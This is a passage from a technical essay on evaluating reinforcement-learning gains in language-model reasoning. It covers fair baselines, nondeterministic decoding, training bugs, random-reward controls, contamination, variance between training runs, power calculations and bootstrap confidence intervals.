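These are the largest differences found, and they include answer noise. For the Open-RS models, an average of ten evaluations on AIME 2024 has a standard error of about 2 points. The best and worst of five such averages would differ by 4 or 5 points by chance, so the hardware probably explains only part of the 8 points. The 4.5-point difference between the two frameworks comes from one model, s1.1, evaluated three times in each, and has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The other model tested scored exactly the same in both.

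Temperature has a clearer effect. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy on all three tests that Hochlehnert and colleagues used, so evaluating a baseline at temperature zero may well underestimate its accuracy.

Limits on output length also matter, because a model that reaches the limit before giving its answer gets no credit. Published evaluations have set limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. If RL changes the length of answers, a tight limit can favor either the baseline or the trained model. In one experiment described below, RL shortened the average answer from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700. With a limit of 4,000, such a model would score higher partly because more of its answers would finish in time.

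The best prompt depends on the model. Instruction-tuned models do best with a mathematics prompt in their own chat format, while base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better with no format at all.

Testing both models with identical settings is not automatically fair. If researchers trained the new model with a certain prompt and then test both models with it, the new model has had thousands of training steps with that prompt and the baseline has had none. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the best temperature and top-p separately for each model. This is fair only if researchers do the same amount of settings tuning for both models, preferably on questions that are not in the test.

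### Why greedy decoding does not guarantee the same answer

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely next token, which is called greedy decoding. Its answer to the same question can still change with the number and type of GPUs and with how many questions it processes together, although in principle it should be the same every time.

This happens because computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. Many models calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that represents whole numbers exactly only up to 256. Above that, it can represent 258 but not 257, and it rounds 257 down to 256. As a result,

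$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$$

Different hardware and batch sizes add the same numbers in different orders, which causes tiny rounding differences. These usually have no effect. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from different text. Over thousands of tokens, two answers to the same prompt can end up with entirely different reasoning.

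*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, under greedy decoding, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model varied by up to 9% across systems and its response length by up to 9,000 tokens. The paper proposes storing the model's weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32, which makes rounding errors much smaller.

Rounding differences probably act more like noise than bias, since there is no obvious reason for them to favor right answers. But greedy decoding hides this noise, because repeating the test on the same machine with the same settings may give an identical score. This looks like perfect precision, even though another machine would have given a different score.

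### Software bugs in the baseline

A baseline can also be too weak because something went wrong during training, and careful testing can't fix the comparison.

The standard way to train a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on expert solutions, followed by RL. Several papers proposed mixed-policy methods, which combine the two in a single stage, and reported better results than the standard pipeline. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this advantage to two bugs in popular training software.

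The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, which many other training programs use. When a batch of examples is too large for a GPU's memory, the software processes it in smaller pieces, adds up the gradients (the directions in which to adjust the model), and makes one update. To save more memory, DeepSpeed can do the update on the computer's main processor. In that mode, it copied over only the gradients from the first piece and silently discarded the rest.

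The other bug was in how OpenRLHF, a training framework, averaged the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). It averaged the loss within each piece of the batch, then averaged the results. If one piece has 100 tokens and another has 900, each token in the short piece counts nine times as much as a token in the long one, when all tokens should count equally.

Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with each combination of fixes, three times each, and averaged the scores on six tests:

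| SFT version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both bugs | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Loss bug fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| Separate software (verl) | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The "±" is the standard deviation across the three training runs. For the version with both bugs, it gives a narrow 95% confidence interval of about 46 to 50, which excludes the correct score of 54. Training in separate software revealed the problem, which more runs would not have done because every run had the same bugs. The mixed-policy methods did not use DeepSpeed, so its bug weakened only the baselines they were compared with.

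The paper on another method, SRFT, used poorly chosen settings for its SFT baseline. It trained the baseline with a tenth of the learning rate that the other papers used and reported an average of 49.7 for it. Limozin and colleagues got 53.8 with the usual settings, which reduces SRFT's lead over SFT alone from about 6 points to 2.

With everything corrected, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, 3.8 points more than SRFT, the best mixed-policy method. SRFT's score comes from its own paper, and scores from different laboratories may not be comparable. When Limozin and colleagues retrained LUFFY, another mixed-policy method, it averaged 46.3, compared with 50.1 in its developers' published results. That difference is also 3.8 points, but it suggests that Limozin and colleagues used a harsher test setup than the original, so it probably does not explain the lead over SRFT.

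On Llama-3.1 8B, a general-purpose model from Meta, the corrected pipeline scored 43.7 against 21.5 for the best competitor, a gap much too large for test settings to explain. Mixed-policy training might still help after a proper SFT stage, a combination none of the papers had tried, and SRFT kept a small lead on tests outside mathematics.

### Random rewards as a control

Even with a fair baseline, a gain after RL does not prove that the model learned from the reward, because something else about the training may have helped. To check, researchers can train another copy of the model in the same way but decide each reward by coin toss. This copy serves as a control, like a placebo group in a drug trial. Researchers should credit the new reward only with the gain beyond what random rewards produce. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points and correct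 ones by 29.1, so using the right answers added about 8 points.

Random rewards can raise a score because GRPO limits how far one update may change the probability of each token, typically to within 20% of its old value. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. For a token at 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit of 72% applies. Random increases and decreases therefore don't quite cancel, and they favor whatever the model already tends to do.

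Qwen2.5-Math 7B often writes Python code while solving a problem, even though it can't run the code. Before RL, it did so in 65% of its answers, and it was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%, and the score rose with it. Llama and OLMo models had no similarly useful behavior, and random rewards usually left their scores flat or lowered them.

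The result also depends on the algorithm. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards had no effect with two algorithms that do not clip their updates this way, while GRPO's score rose with one seed and fell with another. A single run with random rewards is therefore not a reliable control.

This is a serious problem for papers that test a method only on Qwen. Shao and colleagues tested two published methods on ten models: RL on a single example, and RL that uses the model's majority answer as the reward. Both worked on Qwen models and, with few exceptions, failed on the others. The lay summary of the ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including random or otherwise spurious rewards as a control.

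Wu and colleagues tested whether the subject matters as well as the model. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B on mathematics and on logic puzzles:

| Model and test | Before RL | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| Llama, SynLogic puzzles | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 |
| Llama, Operation puzzles | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
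| Qwen, Operation puzzles | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 |

Researchers have argued that random rewards help when the model is already good at the task, as measured by whether it finds a right answer within several attempts. Correct rewards work much more widely. Qwen's result on SynLogic is an exception to this pattern, since it started near zero and still gained almost 9 points from random rewards. Still, the pattern means that even a test on two model families can mislead if both are already good at the task.

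### The dispute over contamination

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for Qwen's gains: Qwen's original training data included the test questions, and RL merely brings back the memorized answers.

There is good evidence that Qwen had seen the test questions. Wu and colleagues showed models the beginning of each question and checked whether they could complete it word for word. Given the first 40% of each AMC question, Qwen2.5 7B completed 24% of the questions and Llama completed none. Given the first 80% of each MATH500 question, Qwen completed 40% and Llama 18%.

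Tu and colleagues instead checked whether the model reached the right answer from an incomplete question. Given 80% of each question's text, Qwen2.5-Math 7B got 58% of MATH500 right but none of AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's release. This comparison is less convincing because a capable model may guess the rest of an easy question, and AIME 2025 is so hard that the model solves only about 9% of it even with the full text.

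Researchers dispute whether contamination explains the gains from random rewards. Shao and colleagues found that these gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, as they would if they came from memorization, but the test's difficulty might also explain the result. Wu and colleagues point to the Operation puzzles, where neither model could complete any question word for word, yet both improved with random rewards. So contamination does not seem necessary for the gains. However, the models' low baselines on MATH500 suggest a problem with the test setup, and if the puzzles had the same problem, some of the improvement there may only be recovery from it.

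Later papers have not resolved this. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also argues that random rewards can help without contamination. It uses training data that Qwen had probably not seen, but the test questions could still have leaked. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to memorized shortcuts inside the model. In its tests, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards, which assumes much of what the paper is trying to show.

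Both explanations are probably partly right. Under either one, Qwen can improve on an old mathematics test without learning anything from the reward, so which one is more important makes little difference to someone judging a new method.

### Checks for each bias

Most of these checks take much less compute than a training run. The exceptions are retraining the baseline and adding a random-reward arm or a second model family.

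| Possible bias | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| Baseline score too low | Compare it with official and independent scores, and retest it with several ordinary prompts |
| Settings that favor one arm | Tune both arms equally, and compare how many answers in each are cut off or unreadable |
| Unequal attempts | Score both arms with the same number of answers per question and the same metric |
| Hardware or software differences | Test both arms on the same system, then repeat the comparison on another |
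| Bugs in training | Train the baseline in separate software and compare losses, gradients and scores |
| Poorly tuned baseline training | Try the settings that other papers use, especially the learning rate |
| Gains unrelated to the reward | Train with random rewards on several seeds, and repeat the experiment on another model family |
| Contamination | Ask the model to complete partial questions word for word, and use new questions of similar difficulty |

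## How much results differ between training runs

Even with a fair baseline and identical test settings, a measured gain may depend on which training run produced the model. When a claim is about a training recipe, each run counts as only one observation, no matter how many test questions the model answers.

On a fixed set of questions, let $\tau$ be the standard deviation that run noise causes in a score, and $a$ the standard deviation that answer noise causes. The average score over $n$ runs then has a standard error of

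$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + a^2}{n}}$$

Suppose run noise is 2 points on a 30-question test, and sampling 64 answers per question reduces answer noise to 0.9 points. The standard error with one run is then 2.2 points. Sampling ten times as many answers would lower it only to 2.0, while averaging ten runs would lower it to 0.7. Below, $\sigma = \sqrt{\tau^2 + a^2}$ is the observed spread of scores across runs.

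### Earlier evidence from games and simulated robots

Researchers who trained neural networks to play video games and control simulated robots encountered this problem first. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained a standard algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a misleading split is not hard to find by searching. But readers of a paper with five runs per arm also see just one split, and they can't tell whether it is misleading.

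In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) used statistical power analysis to choose the number of training runs. A researcher decides the smallest gain worth detecting, estimates $\sigma$ from pilot runs, and calculates how many runs the comparison needs. Colas et al. warned that an estimate of $\sigma$ from a few pilot runs tends to be too low.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) tested how using few training runs affects published rankings of algorithms. They ran several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and found that the ranking was often uncertain with only a handful of runs, as in most papers.

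### Measurements on language models

Measured spreads between language-model fine-tuning runs range from less than half a point to more than 16 points. Some runs do end up closer together, as might be expected when they start from a trained model instead of random weights, but others don't.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained R1-Distill models with GRPO and with VEPO, a variant it introduced that favors correct solutions the model rarely produces. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (Cao, Wen and Chen, 2026) compared GRPO with Cue-GRPO, which gives more credit to correct solutions with an unusual form. Both papers used three training seeds per method.

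Two other groups used supervised fine-tuning, also with three seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, taught a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration, changing only the seed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PARETORSI-GYM*, had AI agents choose the training data for small models in five subjects.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports the most runs. In it, Mao, Yu and colleagues trained versions of OLMo, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with random rewards.

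| Experiment | Runs per condition | What the score covers | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 3 | Six mathematics tests, 32 answers per question | 0.4 to 0.6 points |
| Cao and colleagues | 3 | 90 AIME questions, 256 answers each | 0.2 and 0.6 points |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 | One test per subject | Mostly 1 to 3 points, at most 6.9 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 3 | Three Greek tests, one answer per question | 4.4 points |
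| Mao and colleagues | 16 | Synthetic arithmetic problems | At least 16 points |

The last figure follows from results that Mao and colleagues report for one condition. The model started at 13.5%, the 16 runs gained 4.5 points on average, and the best run ended at 80.0%. The best run therefore gained 66.5 points, and the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. The standard deviation across all 16 runs must be at least 16 points, whatever the other 15 scored individually.

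Three runs drawn at random from these 16 would not include the best one 81% of the time, and would then typically show almost no gain. The other 19% of the time, they would show an average gain of about 22 points. Two laboratories could therefore correctly run the same experiment with three seeds each and publish opposite conclusions.

### Why the measurements disagree

Part of the difference comes from how much each score averages over. The VEPO score combines six tests. If the noise on each were independent, a single test would vary about 2.4 times as much, or about 1.2 points instead of 0.5. The 0.5 points also include answer noise, which has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points under the U-shaped distribution of success rates. Because variances add, removing it leaves a standard deviation of about 0.4 points for run noise alone.

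The experiments also differed in what varied between runs. In the Greek experiment, the seed set the order of the data and the starting values of the small set of added weights that the training adjusts. In ParetoRSI-Gym, the agent's choice of data also appears to have varied, because two runs of the same agent shared only 24% of the datasets that either one used. One run of the agent Codex trained only on programming data. The standard deviation across such runs is the right one for judging the agent, but it overstates how much training results vary when the data are fixed.

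A small change in a model's behavior can cause a large swing in its score. The three Greek runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The second run scored lower almost entirely because of one of the three tests, a logic test on which the model labels statements true, false or unknown. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that changing the seed could cut the share of true statements labeled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model switched to answering "unknown". Accuracy on the other two labels barely changed. True statements count for a third of the logic score, and the logic score for a third of the total, so this change lowered the total by 7.5 points.

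The low-scoring run also left out the requested final answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. Other measures hardly differed between runs. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged from 132 to 152 words. Run noise therefore depends on the measure as well as the recipe, and an estimate for accuracy does not apply to other measures such as answer length.

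An error bar based on the questions would not have revealed these differences between runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the margin of error for a test of this size at ±3.4 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is 1.7 points, less than half of the 4.4 points between runs. After checking how much runs differed, they withdrew all five conclusions they had already written down about data and training recipes.

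The prompt can also affect how much runs differ. Mao and colleagues trained another version of OLMo on meaningless strings of tokens, again with random rewards, using 32 seeds. The best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when a line of instructions about solving math problems appeared above the meaningless text. Without that line, every evaluation they recorded stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Results seem to vary widely between runs only when the model already has some useful behavior that a run can reinforce by chance.

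Some of the disagreement is chance error in the estimated standard deviations. The standard deviations of 5.6 and 6.9 points often quoted from ParetoRSI-Gym are the two largest of 15 distinct values, each estimated from three runs. Pooling all 15 gives 2.8 points. If every combination of agent and subject had a true standard deviation of 2.8 points, the largest of 15 estimates would typically be about 5 points, so 5.6 is unremarkable, although 6.9 is still somewhat high.

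Published spreads may also be too small because failed runs go unreported. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book built around failed training runs, describes the published record as the small fraction of runs that worked. If a team restarts every run that collapses and reports three that did not, the standard deviation covers only successful runs and leaves out the collapses that others using the recipe will also get.

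### A gain that appeared with one seed

Cue-GRPO is a good test of how much a single pair of training runs can establish, because Cao and colleagues analyzed one pair carefully and then trained two more. They scored every model on 90 AIME questions from 2022 to 2024, sampling 256 answers per question. Pass@256 counts a question as solved if at least one of those answers is correct.

| Training seed | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, Cue-GRPO | Gain | Pass@256, GRPO | Pass@256, Cue-GRPO | Gain |
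|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | −0.1 | 43.3 | 46.7 | +3.4 |
| 42 (main experiment) | 7.6 | 8.6 | +1.0 | 47.8 | 52.2 | +4.4 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | −0.5 | 44.4 | 46.7 | +2.3 |

In the main experiment, Cue-GRPO gave more right answers than GRPO on 29 questions and fewer on 15 (p = 0.049). On average, it gave 2.52 more right answers out of 256, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.14 to 4.09. This is a pass@1 gain of 1.0 points, with an interval from about 0.4 to 1.6.

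The other two seeds gave −0.1 and −0.5, both well outside that interval. The interval correctly describes how the two saved models from seed 42 would compare on new questions of this kind, and that Cue-GRPO model is probably better than its GRPO counterpart. But seed 42 happened to produce the best of the three Cue-GRPO models and the worst of the three GRPO models. Over all three seeds, the average gain in pass@1 is 0.1 points.

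The pass@256 gain is more consistent. It appears with all three seeds, so Cao and colleagues describe the benefit as most reliable when the model gets many attempts. If the two methods were equally good, all three seeds would still favor Cue-GRPO one time in eight. A single pair of runs on a Llama model also favored it, by 3.4 points, which lowers that chance to one in 16. The gains are small, at three, four and two questions. With seed 42, Cue-GRPO solved eight questions that GRPO never solved, but only 12 of its 2,048 attempts at them were right. Another 256 attempts per question could easily change which of them count as solved.

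The same paper also incidentally tests whether a fixed seed makes training repeatable. For a separate set of comparisons, Cao and colleagues trained both methods again with seed 42 and the same settings. GRPO's pass@128 was 41.7% the first time and 37.8% the second, and Cue-GRPO's lead in pass@1 shrank from 1.0 points to 0.4. Some of this is answer noise, because the second evaluation sampled half as many answers. But the kind of rounding differences that make greedy decoding unrepeatable also occur during training, where each one can affect every later step. Publishing a seed helps others repeat a run approximately but doesn't guarantee the same model.

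### Evaluation seeds and training seeds

Papers use the word "seed" for two things. An evaluation seed fixes which answers a finished model samples, so ten evaluation seeds produce ten scores for one model, while ten training seeds produce ten separately trained models. A researcher can report "mean ± standard deviation over ten seeds" in either case. Varying the evaluation seed takes far less compute, but only varying the training seed replicates the training.

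An average over many answers can also be mistaken for an average over many training runs. *TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared its algorithm with five established ones on six mathematics tests using avg@16, where 16 is the number of answers per question, not the number of trained models. With a 32-billion-parameter model, TGRL averaged 70.2%, and DAPO, the best of the others, averaged 68.6%.

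For a difference between two such averages, answer noise has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, so the lead of 1.6 points would very probably survive another evaluation of the same models. Repeating the evaluation would not show whether the lead would survive another training run. The lead is 2.3 standard errors if single runs vary with a $\sigma$ of 0.5 points, as in the VEPO experiment, but only 1.1 if $\sigma$ is 1 point.

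The baselines in Lin and colleagues' tables suggest that 0.5 may be too low an estimate of run noise here. The 32-billion-parameter model starts 1.9 points ahead of the 14-billion one but ends up 2.3 points behind after training with PPO, an older RL algorithm, and 0.8 points behind with GRPO. The settings may have suited the smaller model better, but run noise of a point or more would also produce such reversals. It counts in TGRL's favor that it beat the best baseline at both sizes, by 1.4 and 1.6 points, in separate training runs.

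Counting comparisons can exaggerate the evidence even when the training seeds are real. *Residual Advantage* (Chen and Pang, 2026) added guidance from a stronger teacher model to two RL algorithms, with two sizes of student model and three training seeds. The average over seeds improved in all 24 comparisons. This looks overwhelming if each comparison is treated as an independent coin toss, because 24 tosses would all come up heads only about once in 17 million tries.

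However, the 24 comparisons come from scoring the same trained models on three tests with two metrics. Only the four combinations of student and algorithm involve separate training runs, and all four would show gains by chance one time in 16 if there were no real effect. The sizes of the gains are better evidence than the count. Averaged over the three tests, avg@8 rose by 1.7 to 3.6 points. That is well beyond run noise if $\sigma$ is near 0.5, but much less clearly so if $\sigma$ is 2.

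A reader can usually tell what a "±" measures by checking how many separately trained models each arm includes. If there is only one, the error bar may reflect variation across answers or questions, but it can't reflect variation between training runs.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose each arm has $n$ independent runs and both arms have the same standard deviation across runs, $\sigma$. The difference between their averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The difference is significant if it is at least $z_1$ standard errors, where $z_1$ is 1.96 for the usual two-sided 5% threshold.

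If the true gain were exactly at that threshold, the measured gain would fall short half the time. For higher power, the true gain $\Delta$ has to exceed the threshold by another $z_2$ standard errors, where $z_2$ is 0.84 for 80% power. So the requirement is

$$\Delta = (z_1 + z_2)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(z_1 + z_2)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

For a $\sigma$ of 5 points and a gain of 5 points, this is $2 \times 2.8^2 \approx 15.7$, or 16 runs per arm after rounding up. The same calculation gives the rest of this table:

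| True gain | σ = 5 points | σ = 2 points | σ = 1 point | σ = 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 points | 44 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 points | 99 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 point | 393 | 63 | 16 | 4 |

The number of runs needed to detect a gain is proportional to the square of the ratio of $\sigma$ to the gain. For a gain of 2 points, reducing $\sigma$ from 5 points to 0.5 cuts the number of runs a hundredfold, which brings an experiment that no academic group could afford within the budget of nearly any group.

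The formula assumes that $\sigma$ is known. If $\sigma$ is estimated only from the runs being compared, each arm needs one or two more runs than the table shows, because the test must also account for error in that estimate. Where the table shows 1, a single run per arm is enough only if there is good evidence about $\sigma$ from elsewhere, since $\sigma$ can't be estimated from one run per arm.

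Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied the formula to their own results with 90% power, which raises $z_2$ to 1.28. With a $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, they needed about 11 runs per arm to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, but they didn't have the resources for either.

Those figures are themselves very uncertain, because three runs hardly determine $\sigma$ at all. If scores are normally distributed, the sample variance over $n$ runs follows a scaled chi-square distribution, which gives these 95% limits for the true $\sigma$, as multiples of the estimate:

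| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

A standard deviation estimated at 4.4 points from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. Because $\sigma$ is squared in the formula, the number of runs needed could be anywhere from three to about 400, rather than 11. Likewise, if three runs give a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the true value could be as high as 3.1, and detecting a gain of 2 points would then take 39 runs per arm instead of one. When a recipe occasionally fails or does far better than usual, as some of those above do, the scores are far from normally distributed and even these wide limits are too narrow.

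Pooling groups of runs makes the estimate of $\sigma$ much more precise. Fu and colleagues trained two methods at two model sizes, with three runs of each combination, and the standard deviations were 0.46, 0.60, 0.44 and 0.40 points. If the true $\sigma$ is about the same in all four groups and the runs are independent, the pooled estimate is 0.48 points, with limits of roughly 0.3 and 0.9. Even at the upper limit, four runs per arm would be enough to detect a gain of 2 points. VEPO's average gain over GRPO was 2.2 points at both sizes, so run noise is unlikely to explain it.

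An effect smaller than the range between seeds can still be well established, and runs that differ in other respects can help establish it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared 15 separately trained models from various recipes, some with a second training phase and some without. They found that the second phase changed accuracy by 6.9 points (p = 0.0008). This is less than the 7.7-point range among their three identical runs, but averaging over many runs in each group reduced the noise enough to detect the effect.

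Using the same seeds in both arms might reduce the number of runs further. In a paired comparison, the relevant quantity is the standard deviation of the gains, $\sigma_d$, and the number of pairs needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_1 + z_2)\,\sigma_d}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Pairing seeds helps only if a seed that is good for one arm tends to be good for the other. The published evidence is mixed. With its three seeds, VEPO gained 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on the smaller model and 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 on the larger. The standard deviation of these gains is about 0.2 points, whereas independent runs would give 0.6 to 0.8. But pairing doesn't cancel answer noise, which alone should make the gains vary by about 0.4 points, so the close agreement is probably partly luck.

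In the Cue-GRPO experiment, pairing runs by seed did not make the gains less variable. The three pass@1 gains had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, slightly more than the 0.6 expected from independent runs. Two arms with the same seed may see the same questions in the same order, but once the algorithms make different updates, the models write different answers and learn from different data. Sharing seeds takes no extra compute, so it is worth doing, but it is safer to plan the number of runs as if it will not help.

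## Confidence intervals and the bootstrap

A claim that one recipe beats another on a kind of question has to account for answer noise, question noise and run noise. Researchers can calculate the combined standard error from a formula or estimate it with the bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the data they already have. The bootstrap needs little mathematics and works for almost any statistic, but it gives badly wrong intervals when researchers resample the wrong thing or have only a few runs.

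### The percentile bootstrap

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, describes the simplest version, the percentile bootstrap. For two models that have answered the same $N$ questions $K$ times each, it goes like this:

1. For each question, average each model's marks over its $K$ answers and subtract the baseline's average from the new model's. This gives $N$ differences.
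2. Draw $N$ of these differences at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average the drawn differences and write down the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 averages and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% confidence interval.

The standard deviation of the 10,000 averages is the bootstrap standard error. The method relies on the sample resembling the population it came from, so that drawing from the sample is much like drawing new questions.

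Hochlehnert and colleagues use "bootstrapping" to mean averaging the scores from repeated evaluations. This reduces the noise in the score, whereas the statistical bootstrap estimates how large that noise is.

### What to resample

The five steps above resample questions. Researchers can also resample answers or training runs, and the choice determines which noise the interval includes:

| Unit drawn | Repetition it stands for | Noise in the interval |
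|---|---|---|
| Answers within each question | The same models answer the same questions again | Answer |
| Questions, each with all its answers | The same models take a new test | Question and answer |
| Runs, each with all its scores | Somebody trains both arms again and uses the same test | Run and answer |
| Runs and questions | Somebody trains both arms again and uses a new test | All three |

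Resampling questions already brings in answer noise, because each question's average contains some. Resampling the answers as well would count that noise twice.

The worst choice is to put all the answers to all the questions into one pool and draw from that, as if answers to the same question were independent. Survey statisticians have a simple formula for the resulting error, which Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested on language-model benchmarks. If the data come in groups of $m$, the true standard error exceeds the pooled one by a factor of about

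$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between groups. When success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, $\rho$ is 1/3. With 64 answers per question the factor is then $\sqrt{22} \approx 4.7$, which is why pooling 1,920 AIME answers gives a standard error about a fifth of the correct size.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which solve the problem without resampling. If $s_{i,c}$ is mark $i$ in group $c$, $\bar{s}$ is the overall average and $n$ is the total number of marks, the clustered standard error is

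$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds up each group's deviations from the average, and the formula then squares that total. If the marks in a group are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If the marks are positively correlated, the deviations tend to have the same sign, so the total and the standard error are larger.

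Groups can also consist of related questions. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests:

| Test | What a group shares | Ordinary | Clustered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | A mathematics problem, in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

### The combined standard error of a gain

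Suppose each arm has $S$ independent training runs, and every resulting model answers the same $N$ questions $K$ times. The variance of the measured gain is then

$$\frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N} + \frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{S N K}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs of one recipe, and $\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}$ is the average variance of a single mark. Both terms have a factor of 2 because both arms contribute noise. The middle term doesn't, because $\sigma_{\text{question}}$ is the standard deviation of the true gain across questions, and the gain is already a difference between the arms. More runs don't shrink the middle term, because every run uses the same test questions. If those questions happen to suit the new method, they suit it in every run.

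For an example, take a $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ of 1.5 points, a $\sigma_{\text{question}}$ of 15 points and a $\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}$ of 1/6, which is 1,667 in squared points. With three runs per arm, 30 questions and 32 answers per question, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 2.25}{3} + \frac{225}{30} + \frac{2 \times 1667}{3 \times 30 \times 32}} = \sqrt{1.50 + 7.50 + 1.16} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}$$

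Other designs change the three parts of the variance in different ways:

| Runs per arm | Questions | Answers | Run part | Question part | Answer part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 32 | 1.50 | 7.50 | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 30 | 256 | 1.50 | 7.50 | 0.14 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 30 | 32 | 0.45 | 7.50 | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 500 | 32 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 500 | 4 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 1.6 |
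| 10 | 500 | 32 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 1.0 |

With 30 questions, question noise makes up about three quarters of the variance, so adding answers or runs doesn't help much. With 500 questions, run noise makes up about three quarters of the variance, so only adding runs helps much, and four answers per question are nearly enough. For 80% power, the true gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 9 points on the 30-question test and 4 points on the 500-question test.

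In the first design, each arm has 2,880 answers. A bootstrap that pooled them would give the gain a standard error of 1.3 points instead of 3.2, and its 95% interval would contain the true gain only about 58% of the time. A larger pool makes the interval more misleading. With 500 questions, the pooled standard error would be 0.3 points instead of 1.4, and the interval would contain the true gain about 34% of the time.

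A hierarchical bootstrap resamples at several levels. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) used one in *How Much, Then Where* to compare FACTOR, an RL method for agents that act over many steps, with SERL, an earlier method. In each round, they drew three seeds with replacement from their three training seeds, drew test items with replacement within each drawn seed, and calculated FACTOR's gain over SERL.

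If each run gets its own draw of questions, as this procedure suggests, the interval is too narrow. Question noise then partly averages out across runs, as though each had been evaluated on a different test. In the 30-question example, this would lower the standard error from 3.2 points to about 2.3. Drawing one set of questions per bootstrap round and using it for all the runs avoids the problem.

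Other papers resample only the test items. *CARE* (2026), a paper on writing scoring rubrics for training, bootstraps the 300 prompts in its test set, so its intervals leave out variation between training runs. Its main run won 47% of comparisons against answers from GPT-4.1, while three retrained models each won 45%. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does better by resampling both seeds and items, reporting the resulting interval alongside a paired significance test, and noting when the test is significant but the interval includes zero.

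### Why the bootstrap fails with few runs

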